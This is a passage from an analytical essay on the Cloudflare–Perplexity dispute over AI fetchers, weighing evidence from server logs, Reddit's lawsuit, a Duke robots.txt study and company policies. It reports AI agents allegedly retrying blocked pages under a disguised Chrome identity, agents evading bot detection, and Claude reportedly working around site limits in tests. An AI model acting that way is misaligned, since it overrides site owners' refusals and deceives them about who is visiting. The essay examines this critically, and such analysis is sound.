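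Perplexity's complaint about the secret method is stronger for the daily request counts than for the test. A reader can follow the test's logic without knowing how Cloudflare recognises bots, but the daily counts depend entirely on that method. Cloudflare had a decent reason for secrecy, since a bot operator who learns which traits identify the bot can change them. Fayolle and colleagues note that the details of Cloudflare's AI-bot blocking are private in general. But Cloudflare could have kept the traits secret and still published how often its classifier attributes traffic to the wrong company, or how many of the IP addresses belonged to Browserbase.

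Both companies had a financial interest in the size of the number. Millions of hidden requests advertised Cloudflare's bot blocking better than a few thousand would have. Cloudflare also competes with Browserbase, since it supplies cloud browsers to AI agents and other users. For Perplexity, a small number made the matter look like a technicality. But Cloudflare sells its ability to tell one visitor from another, and a public error of this size about one of its own customers would have been expensive, so I would not expect it to invent the figure. An honest overcount is much easier to believe, especially if nobody at the company had a reason to look for one.

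Browserbase was the obvious company to ask about the disputed traffic. Its founder, Paul Klein, and his colleague Peyton Casper published a statement, *Billions of agents, one internet*, on 5 August 2025 (Klein and Casper, 2025). They named both Perplexity and Cloudflare and wrote that agents would have to identify themselves if the internet was to stay open. They gave no request counts, and neither confirmed nor denied that the traffic was Browserbase's. The company had commercial interests on both sides, since Perplexity was a customer by its own account and Browserbase was already discussing partnerships with companies that block bots. Browserbase later became Cloudflare's partner in a scheme for signed identification, and did not mention the dispute when it announced the partnership.

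Cloudflare does not appear to have published further data on the two counts either. The August 2025 figures are still the only ones, and each comes from a company with a stake in the dispute.

### Records that would settle it

Browserbase is best placed to check the attribution, because it knows which customer controlled each browser. Cloudflare would have to give it the time, domain and IP address of each request in a random sample from the 3 to 6 million. Even a sample of 100 would be enough, since at most one or two requests should belong to Perplexity's account if Perplexity is right, and nearly all of them should if Cloudflare is right and the visits went through Browserbase. If Browserbase had no record of most of the requests, its traffic would not explain the count, and Perplexity would have to search the logs of its own servers and other suppliers.

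Perplexity's records could show what makes its software use Browserbase. Its logs would show whether the Browserbase visits usually came just after a website had refused Perplexity-User, and which user's question each visit served. Its bills would confirm or correct the 45,000 figure.

Cloudflare could also have checked by itself whether the traffic was Perplexity's. Suppose a newspaper adds a firewall rule against Perplexity-User on a Monday. If Perplexity uses the Chrome visits to get around blocks, they should begin or increase that day. If they come from unrelated Browserbase customers, the rule should not affect them. Websites sometimes add several rules against bots at once, but that should reduce unrelated automated visits, so an increase would still point to Perplexity. Cloudflare's figures covered tens of thousands of domains, and it could have made this comparison on every one that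 had recently added such a rule. It could then have used the average increase to estimate how much of the traffic was Perplexity's, and published the estimate without revealing any details of its fingerprinting.

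## Other reports about Perplexity, and measurements of AI crawlers

Outsiders cannot check Cloudflare's logs, but others had already made similar accusations against Perplexity based on their own evidence. In June 2024, fourteen months before Cloudflare's post, a web developer and then two journalists reported that Perplexity was reading blocked pages from an unlisted IP address.

### Knight's blocked page and Wired's new website

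The developer, Robb Knight, had disallowed AI bots in his website's robots.txt file and set up a server rule that returned an error to any visitor giving one of their names. He then published a post about the rule and asked Perplexity to summarise it. Because the rule was already active, Perplexity's declared crawler could not have stored a copy of the post. Gruber (2024) quotes Knight as getting "a perfect summary", with details that nobody could have guessed. The visitor that fetched the post had identified itself as Chrome on Windows 10 and seemed to come from outside Perplexity's published address ranges. Knight concluded that Perplexity was using headless browsers, which run without a window under a program's control. In a longer quotation in Pixel Envy's *Perplexity A.I. Is Lying About Its User Agent*, he credits a second person, Lewis, with finding the user-agent string first.

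On Saturday 15 June, Knight set up the same blocks on MacStories, a technology site he works on. According to MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites to Block Its Web*, OpenAI's software then got an error, as it should, but Perplexity still reached the site without giving its declared name. Werdmuller (2024) passed on Knight's findings the next day in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*.

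On 19 June, Wired published *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine*, in which Mehrotra and Marchman (2024) described building a new website and asking Perplexity to summarise it. Immediately afterwards, their server logged a visit from the same address Knight had seen, that of a server rented from Amazon. Engineers at Condé Nast, Wired's owner, searched the company's logs for that address and found at least 822 hits on its sites in three months. One of them called this a "massive undercount", because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs. Wired had disallowed Perplexity's crawler in its robots.txt file since earlier that year.

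The count is small, but the attribution is easier to follow than Cloudflare's because it does not rely on a secret fingerprint. Two tests on different websites linked one address to questions put to Perplexity, and the engineers then counted requests from that address. The count could still be too high if the server's owner also worked for other companies, which is the same problem that Browserbase raises for Cloudflare's count of millions of requests.

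Mehrotra and Marchman also made a web page containing only the sentence "I am a reporter with WIRED" and asked Perplexity to summarize it. Perplexity produced a story about a girl named Amelia who follows glowing mushrooms through a forest, and the server logs contained no sign that it had tried to open the page. A summary from Perplexity is therefore not enough to show that it opened the page. Knight's case is different because the summary was accurate and he had a record of the visit.

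### The third-party crawler

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, first told Wired that its questions reflected a "deep and fundamental misunderstanding" of Perplexity and the internet, but he did not dispute any particular finding. In a telephone interview later that month, reported in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*, he said that Perplexity also relied on third-party crawlers and that one of them had made the visits. He would not name the supplier, citing a non-disclosure agreement. When asked whether Perplexity had told the supplier to stop crawling Wired, he answered, "It's complicated."

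He may have been right about who owned the crawler, but Perplexity still appears to have been the company that wanted the page. Wired's website was new, and the visit came immediately after a question about it. A supplier crawling the web for its own index would have had no reason to visit at that moment unless Perplexity had passed on the address.

### How the 2024 reports compare with Cloudflare's

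| Point | June 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Server logs of Knight, MacStories and Wired's owner | Cloudflare's test sites and its customers' traffic |
| Refusals | robots.txt, and on Knight's sites a server rule against the declared name | robots.txt and firewall rules against both declared agents |
| Name given by the visitor | Chrome on Windows 10 | Chrome on macOS |
| Source of the visits | One unlisted address on an Amazon server | Many unlisted addresses in several ASNs |
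| Declared visit first | None reported | Yes, and blocked |
| Other company under similar blocks | OpenAI's software got an error | ChatGPT's software stopped |
| Volume | At least 822 hits on one publisher's sites in three months | 3 to 6 million requests a day on tens of thousands of domains |
| Perplexity's explanation | A supplier working for Perplexity | Mostly a supplier's work for other customers |

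Cloudflare also reported that Perplexity answered accurately about a blocked page, and that the page was visited from an unlisted IP address with a Chrome user agent. The similarity makes Cloudflare's account more believable.

Corral and colleagues accused Perplexity of first visiting under its own name, then disguising itself after being refused. The 2024 reports, however, mention no declared visit before the undeclared one, and Wired does not mention any block on its new website, which the unlisted address also visited. Perplexity may have made all its user-requested fetches through undeclared agents, whether or not a site refused them. That would still have bypassed Knight's server rule, but not in reaction to it. The reports therefore support the claim that Perplexity read pages through undeclared agents, but offer little support for the claim that it did so because it had been refused.

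By August 2025, the earlier explanation had also become harder to use. Perplexity now had a declared agent for user-requested fetches, so its system no longer explained why a visit would be identified as Chrome. Perplexity (2025) again pointed to an outside supplier, but this time mainly to say that the visits had been made for someone else.

Knight, MacStories and Wired made their observations without Cloudflare's help, but all three had an interest in the matter because they publish material that Perplexity was summarising. MacStories called the behaviour "egregious". There were also fewer independent observations than articles. Gruber, Pixel Envy and Werdmuller repeated Knight's findings, and Wired started from the address Knight had found, although it then ran its own test.

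Commenters on the forum Hacker News had already made the argument Perplexity later used in its defence. Pixel Envy's *On Robots and Text* describes them arguing that robots.txt covers only automated crawling, and that software may withhold its identity when a person has asked for the page.

### Reddit's planted post

Reddit sued Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy in New York on 22 October 2025. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the last three of collecting Google's search results in bulk by disguising automated searches as human ones. Google tries to stop this with SearchGuard, which, according to Internet Cases, uses tests such as CAPTCHAs to tell people from software. Reddit alleged that Perplexity was a customer of SerpApi and got Reddit users' posts from the copied results.

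Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's text. Reddit concluded that Perplexity, or one of the other companies, must have copied it from Google's results.

If Google alone could read the post, the obvious explanation is that Perplexity got it from a copy of Google's results. But Reddit described only one post and did not explain how it had kept everyone else out. If it admitted any visitor calling itself Googlebot, impostors could have read the post too. Reddit could have prevented this by checking visitors' IP addresses against Google's published list, and it may well have done so.

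Even if the trap worked perfectly, it caught a different practice from the disguised visits that Cloudflare described. By Reddit's account, Perplexity did not need to visit Reddit, because it could get the text from a company that had copied it from Google. Mehrotra and Marchman had similarly suggested in 2024 that Perplexity built some of its summaries from search engine extracts. A website owner could not stop this by blocking every disguised visitor without also keeping the pages out of Google.

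Other evidence in the lawsuit is weaker than it looks. Reddit sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in May 2024, and alleged that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. The increase shows that Perplexity kept using Reddit's material, but not how it got the material, and citations would also rise if Perplexity were growing and citing more pages overall. Reddit also quoted Cloudflare's August post as an example of Perplexity's "stealth behavior", but the quotation only repeats Cloudflare's accusation and cannot confirm it.

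In a public reply quoted by Search Engine Journal, Perplexity said it summarises and cites Reddit discussions much as people share links. In March 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case (Perplexity, 2026). On the planted post, it argued that Reddit was asking the court to assume where the text had come from, and that even if that assumption was correct, it would not show that Perplexity itself had got past any barrier. Perplexity did not deny that its answers had contained the text. This is weaker than an admission, because a company asking for dismissal argues about whether the alleged facts would break the law, and can dispute those facts later.

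The filing also highlighted Reddit's new suspicion that one of the defendants was reading its site directly. In January 2026, Reddit had seen some residential addresses request far more pages than people do. Perplexity replied that nothing connected the requests to any defendant. Unless Reddit has evidence beyond the traffic volume, Perplexity is right, because a residential address does not identify the company behind a request.

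The case continues. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court allowed Reddit to pursue a claim that SerpApi trafficked in tools for circumvention, and dismissed some others. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, records that Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the decision does not confirm Reddit's test. (Amazon has also sued Perplexity, over Comet.)

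### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

These reports concern one company and a few websites. To find out how unusual the behaviour was, researchers need to observe many bots under the same rules. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, a Duke University study, did this using logs from 36 of the university's websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. On one busy site, the researchers also replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter version. The first version, the baseline, closed only three pages or sections. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third limited bots to one section and the fourth closed the whole site to them, but both exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

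The researchers scored each type of visitor's obedience from 0 to 1. For the waiting rule, the score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the one-section rule, it was the share of requests for that section or robots.txt. For the full ban, it was the share of requests for robots.txt.

| Visitor | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
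| AI assistants (ChatGPT-User alone) | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
| SEO crawlers, which study search rankings | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 |
| Fetchers, such as link previewers | 0.927 | 0.277 | 0.377 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 0.809 | 0.372 | 0.094 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |
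| Other bots | 0.486 | 0.119 | 0.016 |
| PerplexityBot alone | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |

Average compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from 0.618 for the waiting rule to 0.261 for the full ban. Scores for the waiting rule were high partly because many bots already left long gaps between requests before the rule was introduced. The low score for search engine crawlers may also be misleading, because the average may include some of the exempt bots.

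Under the third file, PerplexityBot kept almost entirely to the permitted section, a large and statistically significant change from its usual behaviour. Under the full ban, however, only about a fifth of its requests were for robots.txt, and the rest were for pages that the file disallowed. This was not significantly different from its behaviour before the experiment. Amazonbot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot did much better, all scoring 1.000, but Applebot scored only 0.043.

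One possible explanation is that PerplexityBot was slow to fetch the new file. Each file was up for only two weeks, and fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week. A crawler still following the third file would have kept reading the section that file allowed, and the study would have counted each of those requests as a violation. The sample may also have been small. PerplexityBot was not among the twenty most active bots, so it made at most 561 visits to all 36 sites, though a visit can include several requests.

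The study lists Perplexity as making no promise to obey robots.txt. This looks like a mistake, at least for PerplexityBot. Wired reported such a promise in 2024, and Reddit's complaint quotes a Perplexity help page saying that it "respects robots.txt directives". If Perplexity knowingly let PerplexityBot read the closed pages, it broke its own policy.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports an earlier, much smaller experiment in which seven AI crawlers visited a test site. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, ignored the file, and ByteDance had made no promise to obey it. The Duke results suggest that such promises are a less reliable guide, since Applebot and several other bots whose operators had made one scored close to zero under the full ban.

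Ignoring robots.txt was therefore common in early 2025, and PerplexityBot was far from the worst. But the study covers only part of Cloudflare's accusation, because it does not list Perplexity-User and did not test whether bots returned under another name after being refused.

If Perplexity did use undeclared agents, it was not the only company to do so. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identified itself as a browser. But none of these measurements shows how many companies switch to undeclared agents because a website has refused them.

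The dispute over robots.txt also matters far more to some websites than to others. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 websites of young technology companies and could determine the robots.txt rules on 569 as of 7 October 2026. Of the files, 93 named PerplexityBot, but only three sites blocked any AI search crawler, and five blocked an agent that fetches pages for users. Most of these companies want AI systems to find them, whereas publishers may lose readers to an AI answer. Mehri and colleagues did not measure whether crawlers obeyed the rules. They sell measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but the files are public and their counts are easy to check.

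### Bots that borrow another bot's name

An operator can also hide a crawler by disguising it as a well-known bot, such as Googlebot. Most site owners let Googlebot in because they want to appear in Google, but they can check a visitor's IP address against Google's published list. There is no such list for Chrome, because its users connect from everywhere.

The Duke researchers looked for impostors by checking which network (ASN) each visit came from. If at least 90% of a bot's visits came from one network, they treated visits from other networks as suspicious. They found 18 bots that others may have impersonated. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits (about 0.4%) looked suspicious, and those 33 came from more than twenty networks. For Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, 381 of 15,132 visits (2.5%) looked suspicious. Most of the other bots had fewer than five suspicious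 visits.

The method can mistake real bots for impostors. One of the networks it flagged as a source of fake AhrefsBot traffic is named AHREFS-AS-AP and almost certainly belongs to Ahrefs, the company that runs the bot. The method would also miss an impostor that rented a server in the same cloud as the real bot. The university's firewall blocked some impostors before they reached the logs, so the true number of attempts was probably higher.

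Other programs using PerplexityBot's name to read closed pages could in principle explain its bad score under the full ban. The researchers did not flag PerplexityBot, but this is only mild evidence against impersonation, because their method could not flag a bot whose genuine visits were spread over several networks.

### Visitors missing from the counts

All these scores depend on visitors giving a name. In the Duke logs, recognised bots made 317,532 of 761,956 visits (about 42%). The rest came from people and from software that gave no recognised bot name, and the researchers could not reliably tell them apart. Even their category of headless browsers consists largely of programs that use the default name, "HeadlessChrome", and a program that removed the word "Headless" would look like a person's browser.

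Industry counts from TollBit and Akamai have the same gap. The companies can easily count visits from Perplexity-User when it identifies itself, but they have to infer which visits come from Perplexity when the traffic looks like an ordinary browser's, as Cloudflare did. Both companies also have a commercial reason to draw attention to badly behaved bots.

The gap can make a deceptive crawler look obedient. Suppose a crawler requests a site's robots.txt file ten times under its own name, finds that the site bans all crawling, and then fetches 90 pages while identifying itself as Chrome. Only 10 of its 100 requests were permitted, so its score under the full ban should be 0.1. The Duke method would count only the ten declared requests and give it a perfect score of 1.000.

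Mehrotra and Marchman found no identifiable trace of Perplexity's published IP addresses in Condé Nast's logs, although the unlisted address had made at least 822 hits. A study that counted only declared agents would have concluded that Perplexity was not visiting Condé Nast's sites.

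## Is fetching a page for a user the same as crawling?

The studies of robots.txt count every request for a disallowed page as a violation. Perplexity's main defence was that some of these requests are not violations, because a program that opens a page when a person asks for it is not a crawler.

### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity gave the example of someone who asks for the latest reviews of a new restaurant. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

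1. The software visits a website only because a particular person has just asked for something.
2. It fetches only what it needs for that request.
3. It uses the text at once, and neither stores it nor trains models on it.
4. A visit like this is the person's own visit, as if they had sent a human assistant to look something up.
5. People's browsers do not consult robots.txt, and nobody expects them to.
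6. Websites should therefore treat the visit like a browser's, and robots.txt does not apply to it.

The first three steps are factual claims about Perplexity-User. They are not true of Perplexity as a whole, because PerplexityBot builds an index in advance. Montti overlooks this in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* when he reports that the system does not index content ahead of time. The third step is also only roughly true, since AI services keep short-lived copies of pages, as Chen and colleagues found. But browsers keep copies too, so this doesn't undermine the comparison.

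The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a person's request cannot be enough. Rendus, a commenter on Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping* (2025), pointed out that a person also starts every scraper, so by that reasoning no scraper would ever have to obey robots.txt. Perplexity's second step is meant to exclude such cases, but it does so only if the request is small. Rendus told ChatGPT to collect all the content on slashdot.org. A program that carried out this request could fetch the whole site and still be fetching only what it needed.

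Perplexity made a narrower version of the argument in 2024. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* quotes a Perplexity spokesperson, Platnick, who told Wired that a user who enters a specific address does not trigger "crawling behavior". She said it was the same as if the user had opened the page, copied the text and pasted it into Perplexity. That comparison assumes the user has chosen the page. It fits the restaurant example much less well, because there the user only asks a question and the software decides which websites to open and how many.

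For a time, Perplexity gave up even the narrower version. On an undated help page, it wrote that users had once been able to get a summary of a blocked page by entering its address, and made the same comparison with copying and pasting. It said it had disabled the feature "to prevent misuse", but if such a visit is simply the user's own, it is hard to see what the misuse was. Perplexity probably wrote the page after the complaints of June 2024, since it was answering readers who had heard that its crawlers ignore robots.txt. In August 2025 Perplexity defended user-requested fetches in general and did not mention that it had once disabled some of them.

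### What "crawler" means in the robots.txt standard

RFC 9309 does not define "crawler" precisely enough to settle the question. It says "Crawlers are automated clients", a client being any program that requests something from a server. Its example is a search engine's crawler, which follows links from page to page to build an index. It justifies its rules by the inconvenience to a website if crawlers visit every address on it. Just before this, it describes a browser as a client that displays the content of a web page.

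If "automated clients" is the whole definition of crawlers, Perplexity-User is one, because no person operates it while it picks pages and reads them. The program that makes a preview when someone pastes a link into a chat is also a crawler by that definition, though few people expect link previews to obey robots.txt. If the example and the justification are part of the meaning, a crawler is a program that goes through websites by following links, which excludes a program that opens three pages to answer a question.

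Alex Kozak, a policy consultant who used to work on copyright at Google, leaned towards the narrower meaning of crawling in his Techdirt article. He wrote that people had for decades understood crawlers as systems that access addresses in bulk and use code to choose which one to access next. He thought it might be sensible to extend the standard to user-directed agents or to write separate rules for them.

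The narrower meaning seems more natural, and it makes Perplexity's position on robots.txt defensible. But Perplexity-User still differs from a browser, because an answer engine shows the user its own text instead of the page. Koster devised the original rules in 1994. The formal standard appeared in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT, and is very unlikely to have been written with answer engines in mind.

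A Slashdot commenter called allo, who mostly sided with Perplexity, suggested a usable rule. A program need not check robots.txt before opening an address a person has given it, but it should check before following a link it found itself. By this rule, when Platnick's user enters an address, the program can open the page without checking robots.txt. For the restaurant question, it should check, because the user supplies no address and the program has to find them all.

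Under RFC 9309, a crawler's name in robots.txt should also appear in the identification string it sends, and that string should describe the crawler's purpose. In standards of this kind, "should" means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions for good reasons. But if Perplexity-User is not a crawler, as Perplexity argues, neither this recommendation nor the rest of the standard applies to it, and the duty to give an honest name would have to come from somewhere else.

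The standard is clear that robots.txt rules are "not a form of access authorization", and Koster and colleagues advised owners who want to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password. A firewall rule is closer to such a measure than robots.txt is. The museum's rule against Perplexity-User blocks any program that gives that name, whether or not the program counts as a crawler.

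### Four companies' policies

Perplexity compared its agent to Google's "user-triggered fetchers", which open a page when someone using a Google product asks for it. Google writes that, for this reason, they "generally ignore robots.txt rules". For example, Google Read Aloud fetches a page to read it out, and Google Messages fetches one to make a link preview. According to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*, Google's common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically, while special-case crawlers, such as AdsBot, may or may not, depending on the agreement for the product.

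Google is now a better precedent for Perplexity on robots.txt than it was when Perplexity cited it. Montti objected that Google's fetchers were not really comparable, because they read text aloud or verified websites. But Google's list now includes the fetcher for NotebookLM, which takes web addresses from its users and, according to Search Engine Journal, summarises the pages and answers questions about them. The list also includes Google-Agent, which Google's AI agents use to navigate the web and carry out tasks.

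Google is no precedent for a disguise, though. The NotebookLM fetcher sends the name Google-NotebookLM. Google-Agent sends a long string that looks much like a browser's but also contains the agent's name and a link to a page about it. Google publishes the IP addresses of these fetchers, so a website can check the names and refuse any of them. (On Slashdot, allo described an iPhone that visited little-known websites a few minutes after Googlebot, and suspected Google. Another server owner had noticed nothing of the sort, and Willison's mistake about Crawler Hints shows how little such timing proves.)

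The table lists the four companies' current policies for visits that a user requests. The entry for Perplexity is based on Search Engine Journal's August 2026 article *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

| Company | Agent | Policy on robots.txt | Own name and published addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | Yes |
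| Anthropic | Claude-User | Obeys it | Yes |
| Google | Google-NotebookLM, Google-Agent and others | Generally ignore it | Yes |

OpenAI's entry would have looked different in August 2025, when Corral and colleagues praised ChatGPT-User for reading robots.txt and stopping. OpenAI now presents robots.txt as a way to manage its search crawler and its training crawler, but writes that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the visit, the same reason Perplexity gave. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the new wording to 9 December 2025, just over four months after Cloudflare's post, and credits marketing consultant Pieter Serraris with spotting it. The old wording applied robots.txt to all three agents, so OpenAI has loosened its policy.

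PPC Land concludes that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt, but OpenAI says only that the rules "may not apply." In practice, though, ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European websites that had named it in robots.txt, according to TollBit data for the first half of 2026 reported by Search Engine Journal. It did so on more sites than any other bot. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy.

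So OpenAI, which Cloudflare had held up as an example, adopted Perplexity's position on robots.txt but did not change its own position on identity. ChatGPT-User still identifies itself by name, comes from published addresses and, in the tests by Chen and colleagues, accepted a server's refusal.

Anthropic describes Claude-User's visits as user-initiated, just as its competitors describe theirs, but it draws the opposite conclusion and promises that the agent will obey robots.txt. The promise also covers Anthropic's two crawlers, while a separate page deals with the browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude. Anthropic says its bots will not try to get past CAPTCHAs either. However, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's admission that Claude had worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use.

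Many site owners want to control whether these agents can fetch their pages. Search Engine Journal reports that 26% of North American websites in TollBit's data disallow Claude-User, and the same share disallow Perplexity-User. In Europe, the shares are 9% and 13%, respectively. Under the companies' stated policies, disallowing the agents in robots.txt should keep Claude-User away but will usually have no effect on Perplexity-User.

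### The case for treating an agent like a browser

Many users regard an AI assistant as an extension of their own browsing. One user Harrison quotes asked why a language model visiting a website on their behalf should be in a different legal category from Firefox. A US appeals court has since considered who does the visiting in such a case. On Slashdot, a user called allo compared the assistant to Lynx, a text-only browser. Readers may use Lynx because they dislike a site's background colour, just as they may have software shorten an article they find too long. The user argued that if websites can refuse software because of what it does with a page, they will also refuse browsers with ad blockers, and perhaps everything except Chrome.

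The argument is most persuasive for people who cannot easily use a page as its designer intended. Someone with poor sight who listens to an article through Google Read Aloud is effectively reading it. If Read Aloud obeyed robots.txt, a website could block this reader while staying open to everyone else. Perplexity's own examples, such as people researching medical conditions or comparing product reviews, are weaker because most of these people could open the pages themselves.

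Perplexity also warned of a "two-tiered internet", where people's access would depend on whether "infrastructure controllers" had approved their tools. An AI search company that Harrison quotes accused Cloudflare of trying to become the toll collector on the information superhighway. The worry is reasonable, because Cloudflare's view of which agents are acceptable affects far more websites than any one site owner's does. New companies have more to fear than Google does, since few websites can realistically refuse Google. Fast Company Middle East reported that Cloudflare's Matthew Prince seemed to be considering whether to block AI browsers such as Comet as well.

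Perplexity overstated its case when it wrote that Cloudflare's position "would criminalize email clients and web browsers". Cloudflare had argued that websites may turn automated visitors away and that the visitors should accept it. The fear of gatekeepers is also a stronger objection to Cloudflare's default settings than to rules that site owners write themselves, as the customers whose complaints started this dispute had done.

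### The objections

The most common objection concerns money. A critic quoted by Harrison said that agents do not look at advertisements, sign up for newsletters or buy the owner a coffee. A publisher added that each answer from Perplexity made the user less likely to visit the original page. Defenders reply that ad blockers also cost websites money, yet nobody calls them crawlers. They are right that lost revenue does not make something a crawler. But a reader with an ad blocker still visits the site and may subscribe or return later, whereas someone who gets the answer from Perplexity may never visit. That loss gives an owner a good reason to refuse agents. Fast Company Middle East expected many more websites to retreat behind paywalls if agents had the same access as people, which would be bad for ordinary readers too.

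The number of visits is a better reason for comparing agents with crawlers. A Slashdot commenter called Himmy32 pointed out that fetching pages for individual users can burden a website more than an old-fashioned daily scrape. Suppose the museum's website has 200 pages. A crawler that copies all of them once a day makes 200 requests a day. If 1,000 people a day ask an assistant about the museum, and it opens five pages for each person, it makes 5,000 requests a day.

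Defenders answer that those 1,000 people would otherwise have visited the site themselves, and their browsers would also have requested images and scripts. That is true of a page the person would have opened anyway, but not of the other four, or of requests like one that Rendus imagined, in which an agent constantly watches eBay for a good deal on a waffle iron. Such an agent could spend weeks loading pages that no person ever sees. Apart from the request that started it, it behaves much like a crawler. According to Harrison, robots.txt was invented after a badly designed crawler accidentally overloaded a server, so a rule against this kind of use would fit the file's original purpose.

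Critics also object that the assistant is not really acting for the user. Perplexity compared its software to a human assistant, but Perplexity runs the software and makes money from the answers. One commenter on Slashdot called it a bot sent by "another commercial entity". Making money from the software doesn't by itself show that it isn't acting for the user, since Google makes money from Chrome, and people pay human assistants. But Perplexity's interests can differ from its users'. A user may be happy to read the original page, while Perplexity benefits if people get used to not needing it. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity already shared advertising revenue with some publishers and might one day provide the system agents use to pay for pages. Perplexity is therefore no more neutral than Cloudflare about who should have access to websites.

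The last objection is that a site owner may refuse access. Rendus ran a forum whose robots.txt disallowed all robots, and did not care what kind of robot came or who had sent it. Perplexity would answer that robots.txt does not apply to a user's own visit. That may be true, but websites also refuse people when they require passwords, block whole countries or turn away old browsers. So even if a website should treat Perplexity-User like a browser, its owner may still refuse it.

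### Obeying robots.txt and giving a true name

Malwarebytes' *Perplexity AI ignores no-crawling rules on websites, crawls them anyway* (2025) compared Perplexity to someone who sees a sign banning dog walkers and disguises a Great Dane as a calf. The sign is robots.txt, and the disguise is Chrome's name. Perplexity's defence amounts to saying that robots.txt was never meant to cover fetching pages at a user's request. That may be right, but then it is odd that Perplexity needed to present its fetcher as Chrome.

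Search Engine World wrote in *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* that Perplexity had reframed the core claim without disputing it. Perplexity didn't dispute the part about robots.txt, and openly said its agent need not obey it. But it did dispute the part about disguise, denying that most of the disguised traffic was its own.

A program can obey or ignore robots.txt, and it can do either under its own name or another. Suppose the museum's robots.txt disallows all robots from its page of opening hours, and somebody asks an assistant when the museum opens on Sundays. There are four possible requests:

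| | Gives its own name | Presents itself as Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeys robots.txt** | The assistant requests robots.txt as Claude-User, finds the ban and does not request the page. It tells the user that it could not read the site. | The assistant requests robots.txt as Chrome, finds the ban and does not request the page. The museum cannot tell which company's software called. |
| **Ignores robots.txt** | The assistant requests the page as Perplexity-User, from an address on Perplexity's list. The museum can serve the page or refuse it with a firewall rule. | The assistant requests the page as Chrome on a Mac, from an unlisted address. The museum takes it for a person and serves the page. |

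Perplexity's argument is a reason to ignore robots.txt, and Perplexity, OpenAI and Google have all published policies that allow their agents to do so under their own names. But Cloudflare accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt while presenting itself as Chrome, which none of the four companies defends in its published policy.

If Perplexity's argument is sound, Perplexity-User may request a museum's opening hours despite robots.txt. But if the museum's firewall recognises the name and blocks the request, the argument doesn't justify a second request under another name, because the museum may refuse people too. Perplexity's own comparison with a human assistant leads to the same conclusion. If an archive tells a researcher's assistant that it doesn't admit staff from their agency, the assistant shouldn't come back with a false badge, even if they think the rule is foolish.

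The argument also depends on agents identifying themselves honestly. A website has to take the operator's word that a person asked for the page and that nobody will store it, so it needs to know who the operator is. Perplexity's two names let websites distinguish its index crawling from visits for users, but websites can't make that distinction when an agent calls itself Chrome. Perplexity complained that Cloudflare could not tell "a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper", but an assistant that hides its identity makes that mistake more likely.

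Some defenders answer that user-agent strings have never been reliable and that changing them is normal. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that users of unusual browsers often identify them as Chrome because badly designed websites don't work otherwise. The commenter argued that if a website may block visitors based on a string they supply, visitors may change that string. allo added that software that controls a virtual browser commonly sends a browser's string. In that case, "Chrome" may be a fair description of the program, but it doesn't identify who is running it.

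These are good points about an agent that no website has refused, but they are much weaker once the museum has refused Perplexity-User. A person who changes the user-agent string in their own browser has chosen to do so, and Perplexity never suggested that its users had asked for a disguise. If the museum refuses Perplexity's declared agent and a rented browser then fetches the same page for Perplexity, the refusal has had no effect, even if the browser's user-agent string is entirely accurate.

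### Refused for being an agent

The best reply on Perplexity's side is that a fetcher that identifies itself honestly can lose access to pages that an ordinary request would get. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small tests in September 2026. CNN's website returned error 451, the code for pages withheld for legal reasons, to a request that named Claude, but served a normal page to an ordinary request. Most of the time, Claude had not read the pages Saxton asked about. Websites were only partly to blame, since Anthropic's own blocklist stopped some requests before Claude Code sent them.

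Agents that look like browsers are less likely to be blocked. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested Cloudflare's bot detection on seven AI agents that operate real browsers, and the detection caught only one. An assistant that identifies itself may therefore get an error page where a competitor that doesn't identify itself gets the article. The blocked assistant's users then get worse answers, and some will switch to the competitor.

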